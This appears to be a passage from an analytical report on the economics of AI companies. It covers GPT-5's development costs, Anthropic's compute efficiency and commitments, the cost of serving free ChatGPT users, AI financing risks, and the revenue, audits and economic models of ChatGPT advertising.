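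The audited accounts, which came out three months after the revision, show that OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion in 2025, or 13% of revenue, even without its research and development costs. That is worse than the study's central estimate but within its range, and Microsoft's cut may explain some of the difference.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated GPT-5's development cost by assuming that work on it began after OpenAI released o3, an earlier reasoning model, in April 2025, four months before GPT-5's launch. They put OpenAI's research and development spending for the year at $15 billion, so four months cost about $5 billion. The bundle's gross profit was about $2 billion, or 40% of that. At the same rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months in total as the main model to repay the $5 billion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months.

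The weakest part of the calculation is the $5 billion, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge. There is no clean way to decide which research belongs to which model. GPT-5 drew on the work behind o1 and o3, and GPT-6 will have drawn on GPT-5's. Some of the spending in those four months was surely for other products. The choice can reverse the result:

| What counts as GPT-5's development | Cost | Share repaid by $2 billion |
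|---|---|---|
| One final training run, at Matsuoka's estimate for 2026 | $1.5 billion | 133% |
| Four months of research, Sevilla and colleagues' estimate | $5 billion | 40% |
| The same four months at the audited yearly rate | $6.4 billion | 31% |
| Twelve months of research before launch, from the audited accounts | $14.4 billion | 14% |

The last two rows assume that OpenAI spent evenly within each calendar year. Only the first row supports Altman and Amodei, and it leaves out the experiments, failures and salaries that make up most development costs. The study is good evidence that GPT-5 did not earn back its development costs during its four months as the top model. It can't show how much GPT-5's research will eventually earn through later models, and it covers only one model from one company. Sevilla and colleagues think such losses needn't alarm investors while revenue is growing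 so fast, because a model that loses money can still attract the customers who pay for the next one.

### Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic's share-sale filing provides evidence on the same question a year later. It includes a measure Anthropic calls "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure, including training new models.

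| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | | | about $0.40 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | | | $0.67 to $0.69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The first figure comes from Lorica, and Tully gives both numbers for late 2025. The row for the first quarter of 2026 subtracts the second quarter from the half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Dina (2026) reports the fall to $1.72 in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

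The fivefold rise up to mid-2026 is remarkable because Anthropic kept buying more compute throughout. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company spent only $433 million on compute in 2023, and that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year.

The averages don't show how sharply Anthropic's added revenue per extra dollar of compute fell in the third quarter. Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic added $6.8 billion of revenue and $2.2 billion of compute, or $3.14 of revenue for each extra dollar of compute. Between the second and third, it added $5.4 billion of revenue and $4.3 billion of compute, or $1.26 for each extra dollar.

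Expensive short-term machines explain much of the third-quarter dip. Anthropic told investors that it was still getting more out of its compute, but that the short-term capacity had outweighed the gain, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Price cuts had a smaller effect, since adding back the $600 million that Nolan reports would raise the third-quarter figure only to $1.78. TechCrunch, whose analysis Dina relays, thought the dip was more likely a blip than a lasting problem. That seems reasonable for the part due to short-term machines, which Anthropic plans to replace with cheaper ones. But some of the new capacity may have gone to training, which can't be distinguished from a rise in the cost of serving using the ratio alone.

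Anthropic spent nearly six times as much on compute as on personnel in the quarter. Personnel cost $1.7 billion, according to Dina, including $1.1 billion in stock-based pay.

### One line for training and serving

Anthropic's income statement has a single line for compute and infrastructure. Training and serving can use the same chips, and a provider can move a machine from one job to the other within hours, so dividing the bill means keeping track of what each machine did. Without that division, very different businesses look alike. Take two companies that each have $17 billion of revenue and spend $9.9 billion on compute:

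| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing to serve customers | $3.3 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Computing for development | $6.6 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.72 | $1.72 |
| Revenue left after serving customers | 81% | 61% |

Company A could save $6.6 billion a year by pausing development. Company B would save half as much, and its answers cost twice as much to produce as Company A's.

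Anthropic seems to be closer to Company A. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third to serving Claude's customers. A third of the $8.9 billion bill is about $3 billion, which would leave a compute margin of at least 82% on $16.3 billion of revenue, compared with OpenAI's 66% for 2025. This somewhat overstates the gap, since Anthropic's revenue includes the cut that cloud companies keep.

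With that share, the test that Sevilla and colleagues applied to GPT-5 also works for Anthropic, at least roughly:

| | OpenAI, August to December 2025 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing to serve answers | $4 billion | $3.3 billion, if still a third |
| Gross profit | $2 billion | $13.7 billion |
| Earlier research and development | $5 billion, over four months | $9.7 billion, over six months |
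| Share repaid | 40% | 141% |

Anthropic earned back a half-year of development in a single quarter, which is a stricter test than the one GPT-5 failed. Serving's share of the compute bill is the least certain input, because it dates from the first half of the year and may leave out free users. If serving took two-thirds of the bill instead of one-third, the share of development repaid would still be 107%. It would fall below 100% if serving took more than about three-quarters of the bill, and to 73% if serving took all of it. The cloud companies' cut matters less. Lorica notes that 48% of first-half revenue came through their marketplaces, and a 20% cut on those sales would lower the share repaid from 141% to about 124%.

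Altman and Amodei's claim therefore seems to hold up much better for Anthropic in 2026 than for OpenAI in 2025. The two companies' accounts differ too much to tell whether the gap comes from the year or from Anthropic's customers, who mostly pay by the token.

### How fast customers move on

Lorica reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models it had released in the six months before September. That is at least $13.6 billion.

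Such fast turnover helps a company that has just released a good model, because customers switch to it within weeks. It also means that today's revenue will mostly vanish within a year unless the company keeps releasing models that people want. Lorica's main worry is that Anthropic can't easily slow down. Cutting research would raise its margin for a few quarters, since existing models would still bring in revenue, but it would also give competitors a chance to win its customers. For a company in that position, development is less like the one-time fixed cost in the opening example and more like a running cost that it must pay every few months to keep its customers.

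Whether Anthropic can keep paying depends on how fast its revenue grows. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that revenue over the four quarters after September 2026 would total $81.7 billion if growth kept slowing and $193.6 billion if it continued at the third quarter's pace. If the $69.8 billion Anthropic has committed to pay in that period were its whole compute bill, revenue per dollar of compute would fall to $1.17 in the first case and rise to $2.77 in the second. At $1.17, Anthropic would have only 17 cents left for each dollar it spent on compute to cover staff, the cloud companies' cut and everything else, and it would be losing money again.

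## What free users cost and who covers it

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token. OpenAI also serves hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that serving them cost about $4 billion in 2025.

ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by December 2025, and about 50 million people subscribed. That leaves 850 million free users:

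$4 billion ÷ 850 million = $4.70 a year, or about 9 cents a week

This figure is too low because it divides a whole year's spending by the number of users at the end of the year. If the number of free users doubled at a steady pace during 2025, the average was about 640 million. The table also shows the result if free use cost $4.3 billion, which is an $8.8 billion inference bill minus the $4.5 billion for paying users.

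| Average free users in 2025 | Cost per user at $4 billion | Cost per user at $4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 850 million | $4.70 | $5.10 |
| 640 million | $6.30 | $6.70 |
| 500 million | $8.00 | $8.60 |

OpenAI doesn't publish monthly user numbers, so the middle row is only a reasonable guess. The count covers only people who used ChatGPT in a given week. Someone who opens it once a month is counted in about one week in four, so the cost per person who used it at any time in the year was lower.

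The 2026 figure is probably similar. Sacra's profile *OpenAI* gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference in 2026 and reports that ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users in November. If free users accounted for 45% of that spending and averaged about a billion over the year, each cost a little over $6. OpenAI's spending in the second half of the year rose faster than the company had forecast, so the actual cost per user may be higher.

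Some features cost far more than chat. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent roughly $250 million generating about 330 million videos with Sora 2, its video model. The Sora app had about 9 million downloads by December 2025, so that is about $28 per download. TechSpot reports that OpenAI shut Sora down in 2026.

### How OpenAI limits the cost

In February 2026, free ChatGPT users could send ten messages every five hours to GPT-5.2 Instant, the standard model. ChatGPT then switched them to a smaller model, GPT-5.2 Mini, according to FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026). They had no access to the version that reasons at length.

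OpenAI dropped the message cap for free ChatGPT users in August. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced unlimited text chats on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is the only model free users get and the smallest in its family, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). Separate limits on images and file uploads remain. Free users can also search the web and store up to 512 megabytes of files, though OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* warns that the model and the limits can change.

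The small model probably saves more than the cap did. In October 2026, OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Luna was a twentieth of its price for GPT-6.1 Sol, a larger model. Here is what a person who has 50 short chats a week, each with 500 tokens in and 300 out, would cost at those prices:

| Model | One short chat | 50 chats a week for a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0002 | $0.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.004 | $10.40 |

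These are list prices, so OpenAI's own cost should be lower unless it sells the models at a loss. Even someone who chats a lot costs very little on Luna, which helps explain why OpenAI could afford to remove the cap.

A provider can also send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, called *routing*. If Sol answered one short chat in ten and Luna the rest, the average price would be $0.00058, about a seventh of the price of using Sol for everything. ChatGPT now leaves part of this choice to free users, who press a "Think" button when they want more reasoning. Most questions don't need it. An answer with 10,000 output tokens on Luna costs half a cent at list price, as much as 25 short chats.

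OpenAI restricts costlier features more tightly. Sacra reports that ChatGPT users generate 1.5 billion images a week. If the computing for each image cost one cent, the total would be about $780 million a year, so a limit on free images matters more than a limit on free text. Dots, OpenAI's agents that keep working across a user's connected apps, reached the $20 plan only in December 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), and aren't available free. In September, OpenAI (2026) limited subscribers on the $8 Go plan to three hours of voice conversation a day on a smaller model. Plus subscribers get three hours a day on the full model.

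Some heavy users who pay may also reach their limits sooner because OpenAI has begun testing a single allowance for ordinary chats and ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*.

### What OpenAI gets from free users

Subscriptions are the most direct return on serving free users. About 5.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying in early 2026, or one subscriber for every 17 free users. At $4.70 a year each, those 17 free users cost about $80.

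Whether a subscriber can cover that depends on the plan. In 2025 OpenAI spent about 34 cents on computing for paying users per dollar of revenue. If that held for each plan, the share of users who must subscribe to cover everyone's computing would be

break-even share = cost per free user ÷ (cost per free user + what is left from each subscriber)

| Plan | Fee per year | Left after the subscriber's own computing | Break-even share if a free user costs $4.70 | Break-even share if a free user costs $7 |
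|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus, $20 a month | $240 | $158 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Go, $8 a month | $96 | $63 | 6.9% | 10% |

At 5.6%, subscribers would cover the free users' computing if they all paid for Plus, but not if they all paid for Go. OpenAI doesn't publish the split between the plans. The calculation leaves out staff, research and app-store fees, as well as revenue from businesses and from the ads OpenAI now shows free users.

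The 5.6% is the share of users paying at one moment, and the share of free users who eventually subscribe could be higher. If five in every hundred subscribed to Plus after a year of free use, OpenAI would have spent $470 on all hundred, or $94 for each new subscriber, and would earn that back in about seven months.

Free use also builds habits. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, which Sacra describes, found that people aged 18 to 25 accounted for nearly half of conversations and that 73% of chats were unrelated to work. Many of these people will later choose software for a job. ChatGPT can also draw on a user's past chats and files, so users who switch to another chatbot lose some of what made ChatGPT useful to them. OpenAI also learns from the conversations what people ask for and where its answers fail, but nobody outside the company can estimate how much that information is worth.

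A large audience also helped OpenAI raise money, including $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. But investors now seem to care more about paying customers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. Yet Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion in early December, while OpenAI was still trying to raise money at $1.25 trillion.

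### Paying customers and investors

In 2025, OpenAI's paying customers brought in $8.6 billion more than the cost of the computing they used. That surplus was about twice the cost of free use, but OpenAI also spent $19.2 billion on research and development, and investors had to make up the difference. Because money from customers and investors is pooled, either group could be said to have paid for free answers. With no free users and the same revenue, OpenAI's operating loss would have been about $16.6 billion instead of $20.9 billion.

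OpenAI's need for outside money has grown since. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. In early 2026 it had forecast $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027. The two-year total rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so the main change is that OpenAI expects to spend the money sooner.

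OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). That should last through 2027 at the forecast rate of spending. The money raised in March could run out as early as 2028, according to *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元* (鲍, 2026).

*OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that a July 2026 company presentation put OpenAI's total negative free cash flow for 2026–2030 at $278 billion. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after paying for its operations and equipment, so savings, investors or lenders have to cover a negative figure. If the five-year total still holds, subtracting $85 billion for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028–2030, or about $64 billion a year.

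鲍 reports that the forecast assumes annual revenue will grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, for a total of about $840 billion. Computing and infrastructure alone would cost about $856 billion. If revenue fell 10% short over the five years and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would need another $84 billion. The forecast improved during 2026, from $305 billion of negative cash flow in May, even though its computing figure is higher than the target of about $600 billion that OpenAI gave investors in February. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction, so their spending doesn't appear in OpenAI's cash flow. The two computing figures may also cover different things.

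### Cloud partners and suppliers

Microsoft has provided OpenAI with computing at below-market rates, but it also takes a share of OpenAI's revenue. In May 2026 the two companies agreed to cap those payments at $38 billion through 2030, about $97 billion less than OpenAI had been on course to pay, according to Sacra. On $840 billion of revenue, the cap equals about 4.5%, compared with the 20% press reports gave for the earlier share. The $97 billion would pay for free use at its 2025 level for more than twenty years. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, so it gains if the money it gave up makes the company more valuable.

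Other partners both invest in OpenAI and sell to it. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, of which $35 billion depends on conditions, and OpenAI agreed to buy $138 billion of Amazon's cloud services over several years. If Amazon invests the full amount, its investment will equal about 36% of what OpenAI agreed to spend. Nvidia has said it intends to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installs Nvidia's chips. OpenAI has also committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft and roughly $300 billion with Oracle.

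These deals let OpenAI pay for some of its computing with shares. Existing shareholders bear the cost because they end up owning a smaller part of the company, and the partner risks the shares losing value.

### Parent companies with other profits

Google can pay for free answers from its existing business. Its Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. If each user cost $5 a year, Google would spend $5 billion. The actual cost is probably lower, because many monthly users don't come back every week and Google designs its own chips. Google's parent, Alphabet, made well over $100 billion in profit in 2025, mostly from advertising. A free chatbot also protects that income, because people who ask ChatGPT a question may not search Google.

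Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, can pay for its assistant in the same way. In China, ByteDance earns money from video and advertising, Tencent from games, and Alibaba from online shopping and cloud services. None of these companies reports the full cost of its free chatbot separately, so outsiders can't tell how large the subsidy is. DeepSeek has no parent company of that size.

A parent company's money is steadier than a funding round, but chips that serve free users aren't available to cloud customers. Microsoft found this when it gave GPUs to its own products and Azure grew more slowly. The largest cloud companies are also borrowing heavily because profits from their other businesses no longer cover everything they are building.

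### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic has a much smaller consumer audience than OpenAI, and its operations already generate cash. Tully reports operating cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $6.6 billion over the first nine months. Because Anthropic mostly rents its machines, it spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital items in the first half. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion.

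Anthropic's risk comes from its contracts. Sacra reports that about $447.5 billion of Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in commitments falls due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. The remaining $378 billion due before 2031 averages about $116 billion a year over the following three and a quarter years. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute. To keep that ratio with a bill of $116 billion, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, or 2.5 times Sacra's estimate of its annualised revenue in October.

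Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its November share sale raised more than $100 billion. Together, these would cover about 55% of the commitments due before 2031. Anthropic can also cancel a few of its contracts. Cape Fear Advisors cites a $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX that either side can end on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could cancel it if demand falls, but SpaceX could also withdraw the machines when Anthropic needs them.

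Suppliers carry part of the risk too. Google is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest sources of computing, with a hosting commitment of at least $121.3 billion. Cape Fear Advisors also describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company owes about $35 billion, and the chip maker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could have to repay most of the debt.

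### The Bank of England's warning

When suppliers invest in their own customers, the same money can appear in several companies' accounts. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker records $10 billion of sales and owns shares in the AI company, and the AI company has its chips, but no user has yet paid for an answer. If users don't eventually pay enough, the chip maker loses both future sales and the value of its stake in the AI company, and lenders to either company may lose money too.

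The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that the links this financing creates make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

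The Bank also said that AI investment had supported global growth and that the UK financial system had been resilient, and it wasn't predicting a crash. Anthropic's $33 billion of revenue in nine months shows that a lot of money comes from users. But OpenAI is a weak point, because it depends on new funding and several suppliers depend on it. 鲍 notes that Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data-centre business expect much of their future revenue to come from OpenAI contracts.

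### What would force a free version to shrink

The obvious threat is a shortage of investors' money. OpenAI has scaled back its current funding round to $20 billion and given investors more time to join. It has no credit rating from the main agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list its shares at a lower valuation, Dina reports. But OpenAI has more than $100 billion in cash and is unlikely to run short before 2028 on its current plans. Closing the free version wouldn't solve a shortage, because free use costs about $6 billion a year, roughly a seventh of the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2026, and without free users it would find fewer new subscribers.

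A shortage of machines could matter sooner. In the earlier example, a 400-token reply costs $0.00024 in machine time when the machines are fully used, but it costs the provider $0.0008 in lost sales if it displaces a paying customer. Free users therefore cost OpenAI about three times as much when paying customers are waiting. The cheapest response is to slow free replies or tighten free users' limits at busy hours.

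Giving free users agents would also raise the cost sharply. At October's list prices, the 20-call agent task described earlier would cost about 9 cents on GPT-6 Luna and $1.59 on GPT-6.1 Sol. One such task a week would add $4.60 a year per user on Luna, about as much as a free user's total cost in 2025, and $83 on Sol. If people come to expect agents from a free chatbot, OpenAI will have to earn more from each user or limit free users to small samples of agent use.

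Competition discourages OpenAI from cutting its free service. If free ChatGPT became much more limited, people could switch to Gemini for free, and Google can afford to offer a free service for longer than OpenAI, which depends on its next funding round. OpenAI would therefore probably limit images, file uploads and long reasoning before ordinary text chats, which cost so little on Luna that limiting them would save almost nothing.

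## Can advertising pay for free answers?

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in about $1 billion a year, or roughly $1 for each of the service's billion or so weekly users. A free user costs OpenAI about $5 to $7 a year, so ads covered at most a fifth of that cost.

### How an ad gets into a chat

ChatGPT shows ads as labelled cards below its answers. In an example from Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026), someone asks for recipe ideas and sees an ad for a grocery delivery service. Only adults on the free version and the $8 Go plan get ads. When the test began, free users could turn off ads by accepting fewer free messages, but Go subscribers could not, according to Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search*.

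OpenAI picks ads to fit the current conversation. In some countries, depending on a user's settings, it also draws on that person's wider use of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. Choosing an ad therefore takes some additional computing.

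Advertisers pay either for every thousand times an ad appears or for each click. The Keyword reported that the price per thousand showings started at $60 and had fallen to between $15 and $40 by the time OpenAI took ads to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In May OpenAI opened a self-service tool for smaller businesses and introduced bidding by the click. By August, advertisers in most campaigns paid by the click or set their bids to get a result such as a sale. OpenAI earns nothing from a pay-per-click ad that nobody clicks, but it still pays for the answer above it.

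Estimates of how often ChatGPT shows ads vary with the type of question. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses, with a low of 6.7% for prompts about games. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reported that the search consultancy SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, reported that by September ads appeared in 47% of US desktop users' chats about video games. A chat can contain several responses, so the two gaming figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that ads became much more common over the summer.

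### From a test to $1 billion a year

OpenAI's ad income reached an annual rate of about $100 million within six weeks of its first ad tests, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations. It then grew tenfold in about five months as the company added countries and advertisers.

| Date in 2026 | Where ads started |
|---|---|
| 9 February | United States |
| 16 April | Australia, Canada, New Zealand |
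| 4 June | United Kingdom |
| 19 June | Japan, South Korea |
| 4 and 6 August | Brazil, Mexico |
| 24 August | European Union |

On 31 August OpenAI announced that its ChatGPT ad business had reached the $1 billion rate, covered more than 40 countries and had tens of thousands of advertisers. Days earlier, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that their ChatGPT campaigns weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

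The average of $1 per user covers all billion weekly users, including subscribers on plans without ads, children, and people in countries where ads had not started or had run for only a week. If a quarter of users, mostly in the countries that got ads first, brought in 90% of the money, each of them would bring in $3.60 a year and each of the others about 13 cents. OpenAI doesn't publish the real split, but it said that advertisers outside the United States accounted for a growing share of revenue, so the average probably had room to rise.

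### How many answers one ad covers

In October 2026, Rijo (2026), in *Explaining inference cost*, used a price of $25 per thousand showings, which is $0.025 per ad.

answers covered by one ad = income per ad ÷ cost per answer

At the $0.002 per answer of the opening example, one ad pays for 12.5 answers. If an answer costs a cent, because the model is larger or reasons for longer, it pays for only 2.5. Dividing the other way round gives the share of answers that must carry an ad for the service to break even:

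| Cost per answer | At $15 per thousand showings | At $25 | At $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0002 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| $0.002 | 13% | 8% | 3.3% |
| $0.01 | 67% | 40% | 17% |

The top row is the list price of a short chat on GPT-6 Luna, a recent version of the small model that free users get. If 13% of answers carry an ad, as Robinson found, then at $25 per thousand ads shown, the average income per answer is about a third of a cent. That easily covers the cost of a short text answer, but only a third of the cost of an answer that costs one cent to serve.

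On these figures, someone who asks 50 questions a week would see about 340 ads a year and bring in about $8.45, which is more than the whole cost of an average free user. Actual revenue averages about $1 a user. Part of the gap arises because some countries and users don't get ads and some people ask fewer questions. The rest is probably because advertisers who pay by the click may pay much less than $25 per thousand showings.

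### What a click is worth to a shop

Advertisers will keep paying only if the clicks lead to sales. Maximilian Kaiser of WU Vienna and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management tested this in an October 2026 working paper, *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?* They used visitor and sales records from 1,898 online shops, covering nearly 10 billion visits between June 2025 and August 2026. Rijo (2026) describes the paper in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*.

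In the United States, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought a shop $0.89 in sales on average, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. Kaiser and Schulze calculated that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to give shops the same return as a Google click. The largest ad account whose prices are public paid $1.72 per click. At that price, a shop gets $0.52 in sales for each dollar it spends on ads, before paying for the goods. At $0.26, it would get about $3.40.

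Those two prices give a rough test of the $25 figure. At $1.72 a click, a thousand showings bring in $25 if about 14 or 15 people click. At $0.26 a click, the same number of clicks would earn OpenAI $3.78 per thousand showings, or $0.0038 per ad, which would pay for fewer than two answers at $0.002 each. With ads on 13% of answers, the average income would be about $0.0005 per answer. That is more than Luna's list price for a short chat but far too little to pay for reasoning, images or agents.

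The evidence for an actual price of $1.72 is thin because it comes from a single account. The $0.89 is better supported, but it may miss people who see an ad and buy later by another route. OpenAI cites an online shop that got three dollars of sales per dollar spent, which would fit the study's average visit if the shop paid about 30 cents a click. It also says a partner found that more than 80% of visitors from ChatGPT ads were new customers, who can be worth more to a shop than their first purchase. But OpenAI chose those examples, and other evidence supports the study. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that ads got clicks at a reasonable rate and the problem came after the click.

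Kaiser and Schulze also asked whether ads had made ChatGPT less useful to shops that don't advertise. Because OpenAI launched ads country by country, they could compare each country that had ads with the 27 EU members, which had none until two days after the data ended. For each shop, country and type of device, they compared weekly visits from ChatGPT's unpaid links with visits from Google's unpaid results, so that a sale that raised both would cancel out. After ads arrived, visits from ChatGPT's unpaid links fell by 6% to 8%. The visitors who still came bought at the same rate as before.

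Some people may have clicked an ad instead of an ordinary link, which would not make ChatGPT less popular. Others may have stopped asking it for shopping advice, which would be worse for OpenAI. The study can't distinguish between these explanations using only visits to shops.

Kaiser and Schulze estimate that OpenAI's plans for 2030 imply about $40 a year in advertising per free user. At $25 per thousand showings, that is 1,600 ads a year for each user, or more than four a day. With an ad on 13% of answers, the average free user would have to ask about 34 questions a day. OpenAI can also show ads more often or raise the price, but shops already seem to be overpaying, so a higher price would require clicks that are worth more to them. Kaiser and Schulze conclude in their abstract that a "Google competitor is not yet in sight".

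### Who sees the ads

For the first detailed study of ChatGPT's ads, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa set up 91 accounts simulating people from different income and racial groups, based on the make-up of neighbourhoods. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them—and what brands are selling*. That is about one ad for every 35 conversations, a much lower rate than Robinson found, perhaps because the prompts were less commercial.

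Accounts with lower incomes saw more ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income was associated with 2% lower odds of getting an ad. This compounds to about 18% lower odds for a $10,000 difference, and nearly two-thirds lower for a $50,000 difference if the pattern holds over that range. The researchers found no statistically significant difference by race, but warned that their sample was too small to settle the question.

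The audit didn't establish why income mattered. Advertisers may have aimed at poorer areas, or the accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. In their Brookings Institution article *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) also discuss who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Real users may differ from the simulated ones because people with more money are more likely to buy a plan without ads. If so, the income gap among all ChatGPT users would be wider than the audit found.

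### A model of who gains

Ads also affect people who never see them, because they change the price and quality of every plan a company sells. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models this effect mathematically for a company with no rivals that offers plans differing in quality, advertising and price. Quality can mean a better AI model, more reasoning or a larger usage allowance.

Users differ only in how much they value quality, a number *θ* spread evenly between 0 and 1. A plan has quality *q* and an ad load *a*, from 0 (no ads) to 1 (the maximum). Its value to a user is

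θ × q × (1 − δ × a) − price

Here *δ* is the share of the quality that a full load of ads destroys, for example because users trust the answers less or hold back personal details. The company earns the price and the income from ads, and pays for computing:

price + λ × q × a + r × (a − a²/2) − q²/2

The *λ* term reflects the assumption that better answers make ads more valuable because the company learns more about what the user wants. The *r* term is income that doesn't depend on quality, and each extra ad adds less of it than the last. Under the final term, each improvement in quality costs more than the one before.

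If the company sells only subscriptions, it gives the lower half of users nothing useful, because a good cheap plan would bring in a little money from them but tempt richer customers to switch to it. With ads, the company also earns advertising revenue from giving the lower half better answers.

Ji and colleagues illustrate this with *δ* = 0.6, *λ* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.15. Their formulas then divide users like this:

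| Users, from least to most interested in quality | Ads | Compared with subscriptions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Full load | No useful service in either case |
| Next 42% | Full load | Better off |
| Next 18% | Some | Worse off |
| Top 15% | None | Worse off |

The top group pays more for the same service. Ads make the middle plans worse, so switching down is less attractive to this group and the company can charge it more. At these values, the price of the best plan rises by about 5%, from 0.75 to 0.79 in the model's units.

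This result depends on the company having no competitors. A ChatGPT subscriber who dislikes a price rise can switch to Gemini or Claude, so real companies are less able to raise prices. The assumption that better answers raise advertising income is also unproven. Ji and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all use the content of conversations or answers to match ads, but they acknowledge that this doesn't establish the effect.

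### Why a limit can beat a ban

A government could cap the ad load. With *δ* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.18, Ji and colleagues calculated the total benefit to all users, after subtracting what they pay:

| Rule | Total benefit to users |
|---|---|
| No limit on ads | 0.032 |
| Complete ban | 0.042 |
| Cap at 78% of the maximum load | 0.049 |

Without a limit, ads destroy 90% of the quality of the cheap plans. A moderate cap lowers the loss to about 70%, so users keep roughly three times as much of the quality the company supplies. The company supplies somewhat less because it earns less from ads, but some of the cheap plans still improve, and the company has to offer premium customers a better deal to stop them switching down. A ban would fully restore the middle plans but remove the money that paid for service to the lower half of users. In this case, users are 18% better off under the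 moderate cap than under a ban.

A cap doesn't always help. With the values in the first example, tightening it slightly from the maximum lowers the total benefit, because ads pay for less service at the bottom and that loss outweighs the gain from less damage to the answers. So the right policy depends heavily on how much ads harm the answers. A small labelled card under a reply probably does much less damage than 90%, but nobody has measured *δ* for ChatGPT.

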